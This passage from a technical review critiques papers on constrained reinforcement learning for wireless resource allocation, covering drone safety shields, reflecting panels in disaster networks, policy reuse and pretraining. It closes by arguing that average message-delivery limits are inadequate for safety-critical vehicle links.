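The paper claims mathematical guarantees that hard constraints will hold during operation. But according to its table of constraints, fixed mechanisms handle collisions and transmission power. Peng and colleagues also assume without proof that every drone has a basic flight controller that strictly maintains the minimum distance. Without the shield, the drones still crashed during training, although they eventually learned to keep their distance. The shield also helped them learn, with the data rate in training levelling off at 55 Mbps, compared with 48 Mbps without it.

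The mathematical results for the learner are much weaker than the claim. The main theorem is that violations approach zero as the weight of the quadratic penalty grows without limit. It does not bound the violations at any finite weight, and the experiments capped the weight at 100,000. It also applies only to the best possible policy for each weight, and a neural network may not find that policy.

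The proof also assumes that any policy that meets a limit in total meets it, in expectation, at each step. This is not true of distances in general. Two drones that are 50 metres apart at one step and 20 at the next meet the 30-metre limit on average but break it at the second step. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption looks stringent and suggest "clipping" as a remedy. If clipping means counting only violations, the limit becomes zero, and no policy can stay strictly below it, as the proof requires at least one policy to do.

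Peng and colleagues tested the policy trained with five drones, without retraining, on groups of six to ten. Broadcast success fell to 84 per cent with six drones and 52 per cent with ten. The data rate fell to 3.5 Mbps. They attribute this to interference, because the drones had only five frequency bands to share. The same table lists message delivery as a hard constraint for the learner to manage, but the learner did not meet it in the larger groups. The distance limit still held, because the learner almost never proposed a move that was too close, even with ten drones, and the shield blocked the rare exceptions.

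The shield might not work as well on real drones. According to the published settings, a drone can move one metre every 20 milliseconds, or 50 m/s, and the shield can make it hover at once. A real drone that braked at 10 m/s² would need 125 metres to stop from that speed, more than four times the minimum distance. The shield also needs the positions of the other drones. The simulation sends these over a dedicated radio channel, so interference on the shared bands does not affect the shield.

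### An emergency network behind rubble

The second experiment by Peng and colleagues simulates communications after a disaster. Rubble blocks the direct signal from a temporary base station to four rescue teams. A panel with 64 small reflecting elements redirects the signal around the rubble. The controller sets the transmission power and adjusts the panel. It has to minimize power while keeping each team's signal at least ten times as strong as the noise and interference combined.

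The panel's elements can change the timing of the reflected wave but cannot amplify it. The paper writes this physical limit as an equality constraint, but the controller cannot violate it because every action is one of eight timing settings. Like link capacity, this limit is built into the actions, so the controller does not have to learn it.

The agent has to learn to meet the signal requirement. In 100 test episodes, Safe-Deep Q-Learning met it every time and used 9.96 watts, while an ordinary deep Q-network met it in 81 per cent of episodes and used 6.75 watts. The ordinary network used less power partly because it left some teams with too weak a signal. Even with no failures in 100 independent episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, which is high for a team that may need to call for help.

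### Starting from existing policies and data

Two papers from 2026 try to reduce violations early in learning by giving the controller a better start.

*Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) combines a new policy with several existing ones, some trained on similar networks and others based on engineers' rules. In each slot, the controller picks one of the policies at random and follows it. Training adjusts both the new policy and the probability of picking each policy.

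In one of the paper's two examples, a base station minimises its average power while keeping each user's average delay below a limit. The delay constraint uses the standard queueing theory result that average delay equals average queue length divided by arrival rate. If 8 packets arrive per slot and 24 are waiting on average, the average delay is 3 slots. The paper reports better performance and much faster learning than the comparison methods, all in simulation.

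The paper proves that the method approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve without breaking a constraint, though a quite different policy might still be better. The proof relies on a long list of assumptions, including a starting policy that already meets the constraints. The probability of picking one of the engineers' rules is the same in every state, even when the network is in trouble. The rules therefore do not act as a safety filter, although the paper describes them as a fallback for unfamiliar situations.

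Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Learning Enhanced Intelligent Resource Management for Cell-Free Delay Deterministic Communications*, reuse recorded data instead. They study *cell-free* networks, in which many access points serve each user together, so no user is at the edge of a cell. The controller maximises energy efficiency while limiting the share of packets that miss their deadlines.

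They use the recordings to build a virtual CMDP that predicts rewards, costs and the next state, and they train the policy in it before the policy controls the network. In simulation, the pretrained policy started with twice the energy efficiency of an untrained one and a delay violation rate of 1 per cent. It needed half as many exploratory steps and finished 4.7 per cent more efficient.

Although the title calls the communications "delay deterministic", the constraint only limits how often packets are late. Xiong and colleagues give a block error rate below one in a million as the goal for ultra-reliable communications. That is a different measure, but it shows that 1 per cent is far from what the most demanding applications require.

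### When a late packet can injure someone

For most network traffic, late packets only affect the quality of service, so a constraint that holds on average is enough. Limits on radio power mostly protect other users from interference. A network constraint is a physical safety constraint when a machine needs a message to avoid an accident and has no safe way to act without it.

Suppose a lorry follows another at 25 m/s with a gap of 10 metres. The front lorry reports by radio ten times a second whether it is braking, and both can brake equally hard. Each tenth of a second of delay in the rear lorry's braking shortens the gap by 2.5 metres. If the rear lorry relies on the radio alone, losing four messages in a row just as the front lorry starts to brake causes a collision.

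A constraint that 99 per cent of messages must arrive does not rule this out. If losses were independent, the chance of losing any given four messages in a row would be one in 100 million. But radio losses often come in bursts, for example when something blocks the signal. If they come in bursts of ten, the same 99 per cent allows a burst every 100 seconds, and each burst is long enough for a collision if the front lorry brakes as the burst begins. A better constraint would limit the probability that the rear lorry goes 0.4 seconds without a message.

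Even a strict limit of this kind should not be the only protection, because no radio network can guarantee that every message arrives. The rear lorry can also measure the gap with its own radar and keep a distance that is safe without messages, such as the one Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prescribes. Lost messages would then increase travel time and fuel use but would not cause a collision. If the lorry uses the radio link to drive closer than that, the link becomes part of its safety system, and engineers have to test it to the same standard as the brakes.
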